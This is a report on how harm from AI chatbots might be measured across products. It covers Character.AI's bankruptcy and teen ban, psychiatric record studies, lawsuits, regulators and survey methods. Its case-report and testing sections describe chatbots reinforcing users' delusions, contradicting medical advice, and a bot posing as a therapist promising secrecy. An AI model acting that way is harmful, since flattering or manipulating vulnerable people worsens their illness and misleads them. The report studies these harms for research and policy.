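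The platform now looks likely to survive. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.AI's app, brand and models with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, backs the buyer. Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

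Existing adult users would keep their accounts, characters and chats, but under-18s' accounts would not transfer, which matters in the states' dispute with the company over its chat records. The account of a teenager who had registered as an adult could presumably transfer with the adult accounts. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the states point out that the current limits on minors are voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them.

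The only sign of where users might go is *DEEP DIVE* (HYPERMANGA!, 2026), a podcast episode released six days after the filing. It promoted an offer by a rival, SoulWorld.AI, to help Character.AI users migrate, but it does not show that anyone accepted. Even a sharp fall in Character.AI's traffic this autumn would be hard to interpret. Koebler reports that the company had already made its product worse to try to cut costs, so some users may have left for that reason before they heard of the bankruptcy.

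### Displacement and friction

People who think that restrictions mainly displace harm point out that a ban leaves the demand in place. Cristina López G., who co-wrote a report on harmful chatbots for the analysis company Graphika, told the Bureau that "you don't eliminate demand" by closing sites one at a time. She said some users were teaching each other to build chatbots without safeguards. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented a bereaved mother in a case against Character.AI, called the competition for the company's former users "a race to the bottom". If the products that users move to are less safe, total harm could rise, as in the earlier worked example.

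Some people will not bother to move to another app, because they would have to find one, perhaps pay for it, and rebuild a character that may never feel the same. When Reddit acted against r/The_Donald and r/Incels, the communities moved to their own websites, and the number of people posting fell by about half and seven-eighths respectively. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a small role-play app, objected to stronger age checks, telling the Bureau they would only drive users away. If he is right, even a modest obstacle reduces the use of a given app. Whether it reduces use overall depends on how many of those users find another app without such checks.

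Both sides could be right about different people. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers use a companion app. Of these, 100 are deeply attached and have a 5% risk of harm, while the other 900 have a 0.2% risk. On average, 6.8 are harmed. If a ban makes all 900 casual users stop and all 100 attached users move to an equally risky app, the number of users falls by 90%, but the number harmed falls only by about a quarter, to 5.0. If the new app raises the attached users' risk to 7%, 7.0 are harmed, slightly more than without the ban.

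A ban also affects people who have yet to start using the product, whom the break-even calculation in the worked example of displacement left out. Five years after a ban on under-18s begins, everyone aged 13 to 17 will have turned 13 after it began. A new 13-year-old has no companion to rebuild and may never look for one. But if small, unmoderated apps become the usual place to start, the ban's effect could get worse with time. A six-month study would miss either development.

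### How to measure the balance

To find out how much harm a restriction prevents and how much it moves, researchers would need to follow people across products. For Character.AI's ban, they could compare users aged 16 and 17, who lost open-ended chat, with users aged 18 and 19, who kept it. Both groups would record their time on every AI product and answer the same questions about self-harm and distress, before the ban and after it. The estimate would be:

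effect of the ban = change among 16- and 17-year-olds − change among 18- and 19-year-olds

This method, called difference in differences, removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a popular new model. The table shows invented results.

| Measure | Ages 16–17, before | Ages 16–17, after | Ages 18–19, before | Ages 18–19, after | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
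| Weekly hours on Character.AI | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | −4.5 |
| Weekly hours on other companion apps | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +1.8 |
| Weekly hours on assistants | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Self-harm in the past six months | 8.0% | 7.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% | −0.7 points |

In this example, the ban cut use of Character.AI by 4.5 hours a week. Users moved 2.3 of those hours (51%) to other products and gave up the other 2.2. Self-harm fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to the older group, so on this measure the ban did more good than harm despite the displacement. Character.AI's own records would show only the first row.

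The method works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the ban. This is doubtful because many people leave school at around that age, so researchers would want several rounds of data from before the ban to check that the groups had been following the same trend. Other companies also changed their rules for teenagers at about the same time. By late January 2026, OpenAI had introduced age prediction for ChatGPT in most countries, and researchers who simply compared the two age groups would wrongly attribute its effects to Character.AI's ban. They could correct for this by collecting the same data from people of both ages who had never used Character.AI, and also subtracting the difference between how those two groups changed.

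They would also need to group people by their real age rather than the age stated on the account. Otherwise, every 16-year-old who evaded the ban would count as an adult, and the ban would look more effective than it was.

Timing is another difficulty, because Character.AI imposed its two-hour limit as soon as it announced the ban, so the "before" data had to exist by 29 October 2025. Device logs could still show how people had spent their time, but few people could accurately recall months later how distressed they had been. China's rules came with three months' notice, and users of services that stayed open could have served as a comparison group, but those services were also changing and may have taken in users from the ones that closed.

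Measuring where people go would take far fewer participants than measuring harm. If the change in weekly hours had a standard deviation of about five hours, 400 people in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a one-hour effect. To detect the fall of 0.7 percentage points in self-harm, they would need about 22,000 in each group, even if people's answers before and after the ban were fairly strongly correlated (0.5).

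## Health records, lawsuits and case reports

Researchers can start with people who have already been harmed and find out which product they used, rather than following thousands of users until a few come to harm. In principle this covers every product, even a model on a home computer. But a search of hospital records finds a patient only if staff learned about the chatbot and wrote it down, and a family can bring a lawsuit only if there is someone to sue.

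### Searches of psychiatric records

Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of 10.7 million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read each note separately, then settled their disagreements. They judged the notes on 38 patients compatible with harm from chatbot use.

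Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The researchers looked only for "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis linked to using an AI chatbot.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
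| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Search words | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | Words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" |
| Cases | 38 (0.07%) | 28 (0.013%) |
| Cases with delusions or psychosis | 11 (0.02%) | 28 (0.013%) |

The Danish total is higher partly because it includes other problems, such as suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six patients) and eating disorders (five). The Danish rate of 0.07% measures something different from OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

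Neither search can show how often patients come to harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research group, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also thinks some of the increase in such notes over time came from greater awareness among staff. The Vanderbilt clinicians began their search after noticing more patients with delusions about AI, so their hospital may have had unusually many cases.

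The notes are also weak evidence that chatbots caused the harm. Aarhus University stresses that the Danish study does not establish cause. The same search found 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot worsened existing symptoms in 64% of the cases, was the subject of the delusion in another 21%, and rarely set off new symptoms.

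Even so, 61% of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29% of another 28 patients who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Some people in a first episode would have had no diagnosis to report when they started using a chatbot, so a survey that identifies vulnerable users by their diagnoses would have missed them.

These searches give limited information about which products were involved. ChatGPT was the only product name on the Danish list, so the search would have missed a note that mentioned Replika without the word "chatbot". The researchers chose "ChatGPT" partly because they thought Danes had begun to use it as a general word for chatbots, so even a note naming ChatGPT might refer to a different chatbot.

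*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the preprint of the Vanderbilt study, reports that "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 15 of the 28 AI psychosis cases (53.6%). The other 13 cases matched other keywords. If a case matched only "AI", the product could have been ChatGPT, a companion app or a local model. Even if the 28 were a random sample of such patients, the 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's share would be about 34% to 72%.

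Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 23 of the study's 40 months fell after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. The timing is only weak evidence that GPT-4o had a special effect, because chatbot use also grew during the study and staff probably became more likely to record it, which could explain the pattern.

A study at South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust, a mental health trust, may give a better breakdown. *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a plan to measure how often records mention chatbots such as ChatGPT and Character.AI, and to review the records of people with psychosis. If the researchers search for companion apps by name, they will avoid the main gap in the Danish study.

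### Case reports

Doctors also publish detailed accounts of single patients. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who used ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and then began asking it for self-development advice. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. According to the report, ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. The man had no personal or family history of mental illness and no history of drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

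*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman in California with no history of psychosis or mania who became convinced that a chatbot was letting her speak with her dead brother. She was hospitalized twice. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT.

The man's case is evidence that a person without a known mental illness can become seriously unwell while using a mainstream assistant. The woman already had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, so her case shows only that someone can become psychotic for the first time while using one. Neither report rules out that the delusions would have developed without ChatGPT. Mania often begins in early adulthood, and heavy chatbot use may be an early symptom as well as a cause. The woman in California had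 also gone without sleep, which can itself contribute to psychosis, before her delusions took hold, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

Three other reports show how many explanations can compete in one patient:

- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to substance use. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.
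- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who had a fever and had not slept for a week. Her parents found thousands of messages, going back three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who had already started treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. It could have made him worse, but it did not start the illness.

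The titles of these three reports refer only to a chatbot or to AI. The brand may be a minor detail to a doctor describing an illness, but anyone counting cases by product needs to know it.

Doctors tend to publish unusual cases, so counting case reports would not reliably show where most harm occurs. Research on groups of patients is scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots with simulated users. A planned study by the University of California, San Francisco and Stanford would compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first.

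### Lawsuits by product

A legal complaint contains one side's allegations, and a settlement ends the case without a court deciding whether they are true. The best-known case against a companion app began in 2024, when Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Character.AI's maker denied the allegations, according to PolitiFact, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that the case has since been settled.

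In its response to Adam Raine's family, OpenAI called his death a tragedy but denied responsibility. It said he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and had broken the company's terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* (Silberling, 2025) reports that four of the suits concern suicides and three concern delusions. All seven accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early and without effective safeguards. One plaintiff, Alan Brooks, says he used ChatGPT as a practical tool for more than two years before it drew him into delusions (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

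More lawsuits followed in 2026. Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker early in the year, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* both report a mother's suit over her daughter's death, almost certainly the same suit. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that also represented Garcia, announced three more suits.

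| Product | Case | Alleged harm | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia, 2024 | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled by June 2026 |
| Character.AI | Kentucky, early 2026 | Explicit and manipulative interactions with minors | Filed |
| ChatGPT | Raine, 2025 | Suicide of a 16-year-old | Ongoing in December 2025; OpenAI denies responsibility |
| ChatGPT | Seven suits, November 2025 | Four suicides and three cases of delusions | Ongoing in December 2025 |
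| ChatGPT | Canadian mother, June 2026 | Suicide of her daughter | Filed |
| ChatGPT | Man with bipolar disorder, July 2026 | Worsened delusions and self-harm | Filed |
| ChatGPT | Habib, Hill and Works, October 2026 | Death of a 15-year-old and mental health harms | Filed |

The table includes 13 suits over ChatGPT and two over Character.AI, but it is incomplete. Other families have sued Character.AI, for example.

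Lawyers also know of people who have not filed a suit. Matthew Bergman, the founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, told the Bureau that his firm was representing around 50 clients over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. Tech Justice Law said it had heard from hundreds of people and families about chatbots in general. Both numbers depend on who gets in touch. Psychiatric Times notes that lawyers now advertise for such clients, and an advertisement that mentions ChatGPT will mostly attract people who used it.

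### Support groups and lists of products

Families who do not want to sue may still contact a support group such as the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that collects chat logs from people who have had some kind of AI-related psychosis. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, became interested after his uncle decided that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off relatives, according to Tech Policy Press. Researchers, partly with the group's help, have analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. The logs can show how a delusion developed, but researchers cannot estimate each product's share of the harm from 19 volunteers. A sample built from chat logs would also miss anyone whose home software saved no transcript.

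According to Futurism, two researchers, Frances and Ramos, linked reports of psychiatric harm to 27 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Character.AI and Replika, therapy apps such as Woebot, and several obscure products. The list is good evidence that reports of harm are not confined to a few well-known products. However, it doesn't show which products had more reports, because the researchers did not give a number for each.

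### How much of the harm is on mainstream assistants

The lawsuits and patient histories make it hard to argue that serious harm comes mainly from companion apps and altered models. ChatGPT appears in most of the suits above, in the two case reports about people with no known history of psychosis, and, if staff used the name correctly, in at least half of the Vanderbilt cases. According to Information Age, all seven plaintiffs in the November 2025 suits say that they, or the relative who died, started using ChatGPT for ordinary tasks such as schoolwork or writing, and that it later became a confidant. Any undiscovered cases on other products would add to the total without reducing the number that involve ChatGPT.

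Some of these people would probably have become ill or died anyway. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of US adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 3% for Character.AI. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, many people who die by suicide will have used it even if it had no effect on them. The lawsuits therefore rest on what the chatbot allegedly wrote, which a court can examine, and not just on the person's use of it.

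Based on the same survey, one would expect about 15 lawsuits over ChatGPT for every one over Character.AI if the two products were equally dangerous per adult user. Ten ChatGPT suits for every Character.AI suit would therefore suggest that Character.AI was more dangerous per user, although most of the harm would still occur on ChatGPT. The expected ratio is much smaller for children, since only about five times as many children in the British survey had used ChatGPT as had used Character.AI.

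The number of cases on a list also depends on how easily they come to light:

cases on the list = users × risk per user × chance that a case reaches the list

Injured users are more likely to sue when the company is large. A lawyer has little to gain from suing Noé Campo, whose companion site Seewa AI had about $100 in monthly recurring revenue when the Bureau spoke to him. Minh Luong sold OpenCharacter to an undisclosed buyer, so an injured user might not know whom to sue. Yet Luong estimated that the top 1% of users spent three to four hours a day on the site, which would be about 1,000 people if he meant 1% of its 100,000 users. A person who runs an open-weight model at home may have no company to sue, unless a lawyer tries to hold the model's developer responsible.

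Large providers also have records that can support a claim. The law firm Edelson filed seven suits against OpenAI over a school shooting in British Columbia, alleging that the company's automated monitoring had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier (Edelson, 2026). Plaintiffs could not make this allegation about a model running on a private laptop, because no provider monitors it. The table excludes these suits because they concern harm to people other than the user.

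Publicity widens the gap, because a grieving family that has read about ChatGPT is more likely to look for it on a relative's phone. Bankruptcy can also distort the count, because it generally pauses private lawsuits against a company. New suits against Character.AI could therefore dwindle this winter even if harm on the app has not fallen.

Suppose that a list contains 90 cases on ChatGPT and ten on companion apps. For this bias to reverse the conclusion, a ChatGPT case would have to be more than nine times as likely to reach the list as a companion-app case. If it were three times as likely, ChatGPT would still account for 75% of the actual cases.

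A ninefold difference between ChatGPT and Character.AI seems unlikely, because Character.AI was in court over a suicide before ChatGPT was and has had a lot of press coverage. A difference that large is entirely plausible for Seewa AI, but Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users. Small sites could account for much of the harm only if there were very many of them or if their users were at extremely high risk. For local models, the chance of a case reaching a court list may be close to zero, so their row would probably be empty whether there were ten cases or 10,000.

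Health records are less affected by this problem, since a patient can be treated in hospital without having anyone to sue. In principle, the Vanderbilt search for "AI" could have found a user of a local model, so its 28 cases are a more useful check on the lawsuits than 28 more lawsuits would be. But the search covered only psychosis at one medical centre, and it would have missed a person who died by suicide without seeking treatment there.

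### Estimating how many cases are missing

When two lists of harmed people overlap, the size of the overlap can help to estimate how many people are on neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose that a list of court cases contains 60 people, a support group's list contains 50, and ten people are on both. The support group has found ten of the 60 people on the court list, or one in six. If it has also found one in six of all harmed people, its 50 cases imply a total of about 300:

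estimated total = (60 × 50) / 10 = 300

The two lists contain 100 different people between them, so about 200 would be on neither. The estimate is rough even when the method works perfectly. If the true total were 300, the overlap could easily be 7 or 13 people, which would give estimates of about 430 or 230.

The method assumes that being on one list does not change a person's chance of being on the other, that everyone has a similar chance of being found, and that every case could appear on the lists. The table shows what happens to the same invented lists of 60 and 50 when these assumptions fail.

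| Situation | True total | On both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assumptions hold | 300 | 10 | 300 |
| The support group finds most of its cases in court filings | 300 | 40 | 75 |
| Lawyers tell clients not to contact the support group | 300 | 2 | 1,500 |
| A third of the cases are much easier to find | 300 | 20 | 150 |
| Another 200 cases can reach neither list | 500 | 10 | 300 |

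Real lists often depend on each other. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, is based on the Danish record study, so an overlap between that database and the Danish records would not be evidence of independent discovery. The entry also counts 38 patients as one event and states that chatbot use "directly led to" harm, which the Danish researchers were careful not to claim. Similarly, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law's predecessor project filed the seven November 2025 suits together, so those plaintiffs could be on both organisations' lists because the two worked together.

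Two lists can also have few people in common because they cover different kinds of harm. Many of the suits concern people who died, while the Vanderbilt search covered patients with psychosis. If almost nobody appeared in both groups, the estimate would become extremely large, but only because the lists cover different harms.

The situation in the fourth row of the table can occur even when neither list copies from the other. Suppose that 100 of the 300 cases involve a famous product, and that each has a 50% chance of reaching the court list and a 40% chance of reaching the support group. The other 200 cases involve little-known apps, and each has a 5% chance of reaching the court list and the same chance of reaching the support group. On average, the court list would still contain 60 cases and the support group 50, but about 20 cases would be on both, so the estimate would be about half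 the true total.

Researchers could correct for this by making a separate estimate for each product. For the famous product, the lists would contain 50 and 40 people with 20 on both, which correctly gives 100. For the little-known apps, the lists would contain ten people each, with an expected overlap of half a person. Usually nobody would be on both lists, and the formula would divide by zero. The method therefore works best for the product whose cases are already easiest to find.

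A third list, such as hospital records, would help researchers detect whether the first two depend on each other. But adding lists cannot reveal cases that have no chance of appearing on any of them. In the last row of the table, the estimate would stay at 300 whether there were 200 hidden cases or 2,000.

Researchers also have to recognise the same person on different lists. This is difficult even with public lawsuits, as the two reports of the Canadian mother's case show, and harder with health records. Privacy rules prevented the Danish researchers from describing the 38 patients' exact symptoms or giving the number of patients in any category with fewer than five. Matching those patients with a lawyer's clients would require permission to see the names on both lists.

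## How harm could be monitored across all AI products

Lawsuits, patient records and support groups provide some evidence of harm, but they define harm in different ways and may miss cases involving little-known products. A system designed for monitoring could combine compulsory reports from companies, measurements by outsiders and data that companies agree to share.

### Notices to companion apps

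eSafety can order a company to explain how it meets Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations, a set of government standards for online services. Companies that ignore a notice face civil penalties, and eSafety can publish summaries of the answers. On 16 October 2025, it sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI.

The answers revealed weaknesses that outsiders would have struggled to confirm. None of the four companies had robust age checks between July and September 2025, relying instead on app store ratings or the ages users gave. Chai took no action even when it found users younger than its rules allowed.

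Some of the companies also knew little about how well their safety tools worked. When eSafety asked for each tool's error rate, Chub AI had no figures, Nomi no longer recorded some and did not know others, and Chai described its rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI had no error rate either, but it measured precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases detected). Correcting a count of flagged conversations for a tool's errors requires both figures, so Character.AI may be able to do this, while the other three cannot. eSafety did not publish Character.AI's figures.

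Counts of users' complaints were even harder to compare, because eSafety asked only for reports that the company had confirmed as breaches of its own terms. A company whose terms prohibited less could therefore report fewer breaches. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography in the three months, and Chai confirmed 504. Chub AI's terms did not mention pornography or specifically prohibit encouraging self-harm, so complaints about either would not have counted.

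One of Chai's answers to eSafety also seems to conflict with eSafety's findings. Chai said that when it detected self-harm in users' messages, it passed them to a separate model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm". But eSafety concluded that Chai did not direct these users to help. A few test conversations could have shown what users received.

The notices may still have changed the products. Nomi reported improvements in detecting self-harm material, Character.AI introduced age checks for Australian users, and Chai ended free access in Australia in March 2026. One-off notices like these cannot show a trend, but eSafety can also require periodic reports, which could. The published answers mostly describe safeguards and do not show how many people talked about suicide on each app or what happened to them.

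### The FTC inquiry and British law

The US inquiry covered larger companies. In September 2025, the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers from their chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *FTC opens inquiry into AI chatbots and their impact on children* lists Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Only Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, also received a notice from eSafety. The FTC's list did not include Anthropic or the makers of Replika, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI.

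According to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, the companies had 45 days to answer, but publication can take much longer. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029. The inquiry is a study, not a case against any company, and is separate from the subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

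Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom demand information from the services the Act covers, but legislators wrote it mainly for social media and search engines. In November 2024, Ofcom explained that the Act covered chatbots if, for example, users could share content or their own characters with each other, or if the chatbot searched several websites. A companion chatbot that only talked privately to one person could therefore fall outside the Act, even if it posed the same risk to that person as one on a site with a public gallery of characters.

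### What California will require

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from 1 July 2027 (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22603*). They must state how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year and describe how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The first reports should therefore cover 2026. The office will publish data from the reports.

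The law could cover more than apps sold as companions. The California State Assembly's summary defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT arguably fits that definition. The law exempts some products, including bots used only for customer service and video game characters that can discuss only the game. The reporting duty applies to whoever offers the chatbot to Californians, so a companion app would have to report, but the lab that supplies its model would not. Presumably, nobody would have to report on people who run a model at home for their own use.

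The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier, stronger draft describes regular audits by independent third parties and annual reports on suicide-related interactions. The reporting section that became law does not require audits, and the only number companies must report is their count of crisis referrals. Reports may include "only the information listed", which rules out the number of users. If one company reports 10,000 referrals and another reports 1,000, readers will need another source to learn whether the first simply has ten times as many users. The section also does not limit the count to users in California, so companies could count different populations.

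More such laws may follow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that rules that differ by state would make compliance harder. Ambrose, who works at the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, opposes blanket bans and age verification but supports transparency. Reporting duties may therefore be easier to agree on than restrictions. But if each state defines a crisis differently, companies will have to produce many reports whose figures can't be added together.

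### Checking referral counts with product tests

The number of referrals a company reports depends on how its products respond to crises as well as how many occur. When simulated users had a suicide plan in MIRROR-Eval, assistants referred them to help in 96.7% of conversations and companion apps did so in 17.9%. If each group of products had 1,000 such conversations with real users and made referrals at the same rates, the assistants would report 967 referrals and the apps 179. The apps would appear to have less than a fifth as many crises because they more often failed to refer users to help.

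Routine product tests could correct for this:

estimated crisis conversations = (referrals − unneeded referrals) ÷ share of crisis conversations that lead to a referral

For the apps, dividing 179 by 0.179 gives the correct 1,000. Adjusting for unneeded referrals can matter just as much. If an assistant also had 100,000 ordinary conversations and gave an unneeded referral in 1% of them, its referral count would more than double, from 967 to 1,967. Testers would therefore need to test products on ordinary conversations as well as crises.

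To be useful for monitoring, the tests would have to use the same personas on every major product each month, through the website or app that the public uses, and record the date and version. Some personas should change each month so that companies cannot train their models to pass. The results would still be reliable only to the extent that the personas resemble real users.

Testers can also find problems that a crisis test would miss. In a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay "just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*).

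Tests can include popular open-weight models, with or without their safety training. But they cannot show who runs these models at home, or with what instructions.

### Surveys, panels and donated chats

Repeated surveys would provide the missing user numbers. Each survey would need to use the same definition of a companion app and the same questions about mental health, so that a change in wording is not mistaken for a change in behaviour. Each would also need to ask about the past four weeks and list mainstream assistants, companion apps and models run on the user's own computer.

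A survey designed to measure current use may be too small to detect a trend. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 children, 4% had used an AI companion in the past four weeks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%, researchers would need about 6,700 children in each of two surveys. With 1,950 in each, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 6%.

Some people will not admit to using a companion or harming themselves. A method called randomised response can protect them. Each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is true, but researchers can still estimate the share of people (p) for whom it is:

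share answering "yes" = p/2 + 1/4

If 30% answer "yes", p is 10%. At that level, the protection means the survey needs about nine times as many people to be as precise as one with honest direct answers. Some respondents may also not follow the instructions.

Panels of volunteers can measure use without relying on memory. They install software that records which apps and websites they open and for how long, and answer short questionnaires about their mood. Stanford's Human Screenome Project takes a screenshot every five seconds while a volunteer's phone is in use. A panel of 10,000 people in which 4% used a companion would include 400 companion users, roughly the number needed in each group to detect a one-hour change in weekly use after a ban. If Character.AI closed, such a panel could show within days whether its users had switched to ChatGPT or another companion, or had not replaced it.

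Recording software on phones would miss a model running on a home computer, so the panel would have to cover both devices. The panel would also miss people who refuse to be recorded, who may be the same people who choose a private model. And it would include few people in severe crisis. If 0.15% of participants showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a panel of 10,000 would include about 15 such people.

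Donated chats show what the chatbot wrote. In the Stanford study of Character.AI, 237 of 1,131 participants donated their chat histories. A donation tool can run on the user's device and remove names before anything leaves it, and the user can then delete other passages. This also works for a local model if the software saved the conversation. Researchers could invite a random subset of a panel to donate and compare donors with those who declined, which would show at least some of the bias in who donates. But people who died or became seriously ill often cannot donate, so researchers would also need evidence from hospitals and coroners.

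### Questions in clinics, crisis lines and death investigations

The Danish and Vanderbilt researchers could find only patients whose records happened to mention chatbot use. Clinics could ask every psychiatric patient which AI products they used in the past month, whether they discussed their feelings or symptoms with a chatbot, and how it replied. Staff should ask even when they see no link between chatbot use and the illness, because researchers also need to know how many such patients used each product.

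Suppose that 120 of 1,000 patients in crisis had used a companion app in the past month, compared with 60 of 1,000 people of similar age and background who were not in crisis. The odds ratio would be:

(120/880) ÷ (60/940) = 2.1

If 650 people in each group had used an assistant, the odds ratio for assistants would be 1. A higher ratio for companion apps would be a warning sign, although it could arise because people already close to a crisis choose those apps. Answers about what the chatbot wrote and when the symptoms began would help to distinguish this from harm caused by the apps.

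Crisis lines could ask a shorter version once the caller is safe. This would reach people who never go to hospital, but staff should not delay help to complete a form. Some callers will hang up before the question or prefer not to answer it.

Existing systems for investigating deaths could also collect information about AI use. The US National Violent Death Reporting System combines death certificates with reports from coroners, medical examiners and police. A standard field could record whether investigators had looked for AI conversations, which product they found and what it had written. Without a record of whether they had looked, a blank could mean either that they found no conversations or that they never checked. In Britain, Ofcom can require a regulated service to provide information about a child's use of it when a coroner is investigating the child's death. If the model ran on a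 home computer, investigators would need the computer itself.

### Common definitions and shared signals

Companies could make their harm figures far more useful by calculating them the same way, with the same denominator. If 2,100 Americans came to harm on Character.AI in a month, the rate would be one in 10,000 of its 21 million US accounts, but about one in 800 of the 1.7 million monthly US website visitors that Similarweb estimated. Both rates would be correct, but a reader who compared the first with another company's rate per visitor would think Character.AI much safer than it was.

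Estimates of time spent on Character.AI vary as much. Similarweb's figures imply that US visitors spent nearly eight hours a month on the website. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports a court filing's average of two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, for the company's 12 million monthly users worldwide. The two estimates cover different people and dates, and Similarweb's omits the mobile app.

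Providers also need common definitions of harm and a way to compare their classifiers. An independent body could give every company the same set of test conversations. One company might report signs of suicidal planning among 0.15% of users with a classifier that detects only half the test cases, while another reports 0.30% with a classifier that detects 90%. Assuming no false flags, the corrected rates would be 0.30% and 0.33%, so most of the apparent twofold difference would come from the classifiers.

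Incident databases collect cases from news reports and other public sources, so in principle they can include any product. They are useful for spotting new kinds of harm, but the number of entries does not show how many people were harmed. One entry can describe a single death, a study of 38 patients or a test in which adults posed as children.

Social media companies go further by sharing warning signals. Through Lantern, a scheme started in 2023, companies exchange information about accounts and material linked to child sexual abuse. Through Thrive, which Meta, Snap and TikTok joined in 2024, they share digital fingerprints of images and videos that promote suicide or self-harm. If one company removes a video, another can use the fingerprint to find copies of it. Several members of these schemes, including Google, Meta and Snap, also run chatbots.

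Thrive's method would not work for most chatbot conversations, because almost every conversation is unique. It could work for a character that encourages users to hurt themselves, if someone uploads it to several companion sites. To recognise the same distressed person on two services, companies would have to share information about that person, as companies in Lantern do for suspected abusers. But a suicidal teenager is not suspected of abuse, and might stop confiding in anyone if they learned that one company could warn the others.

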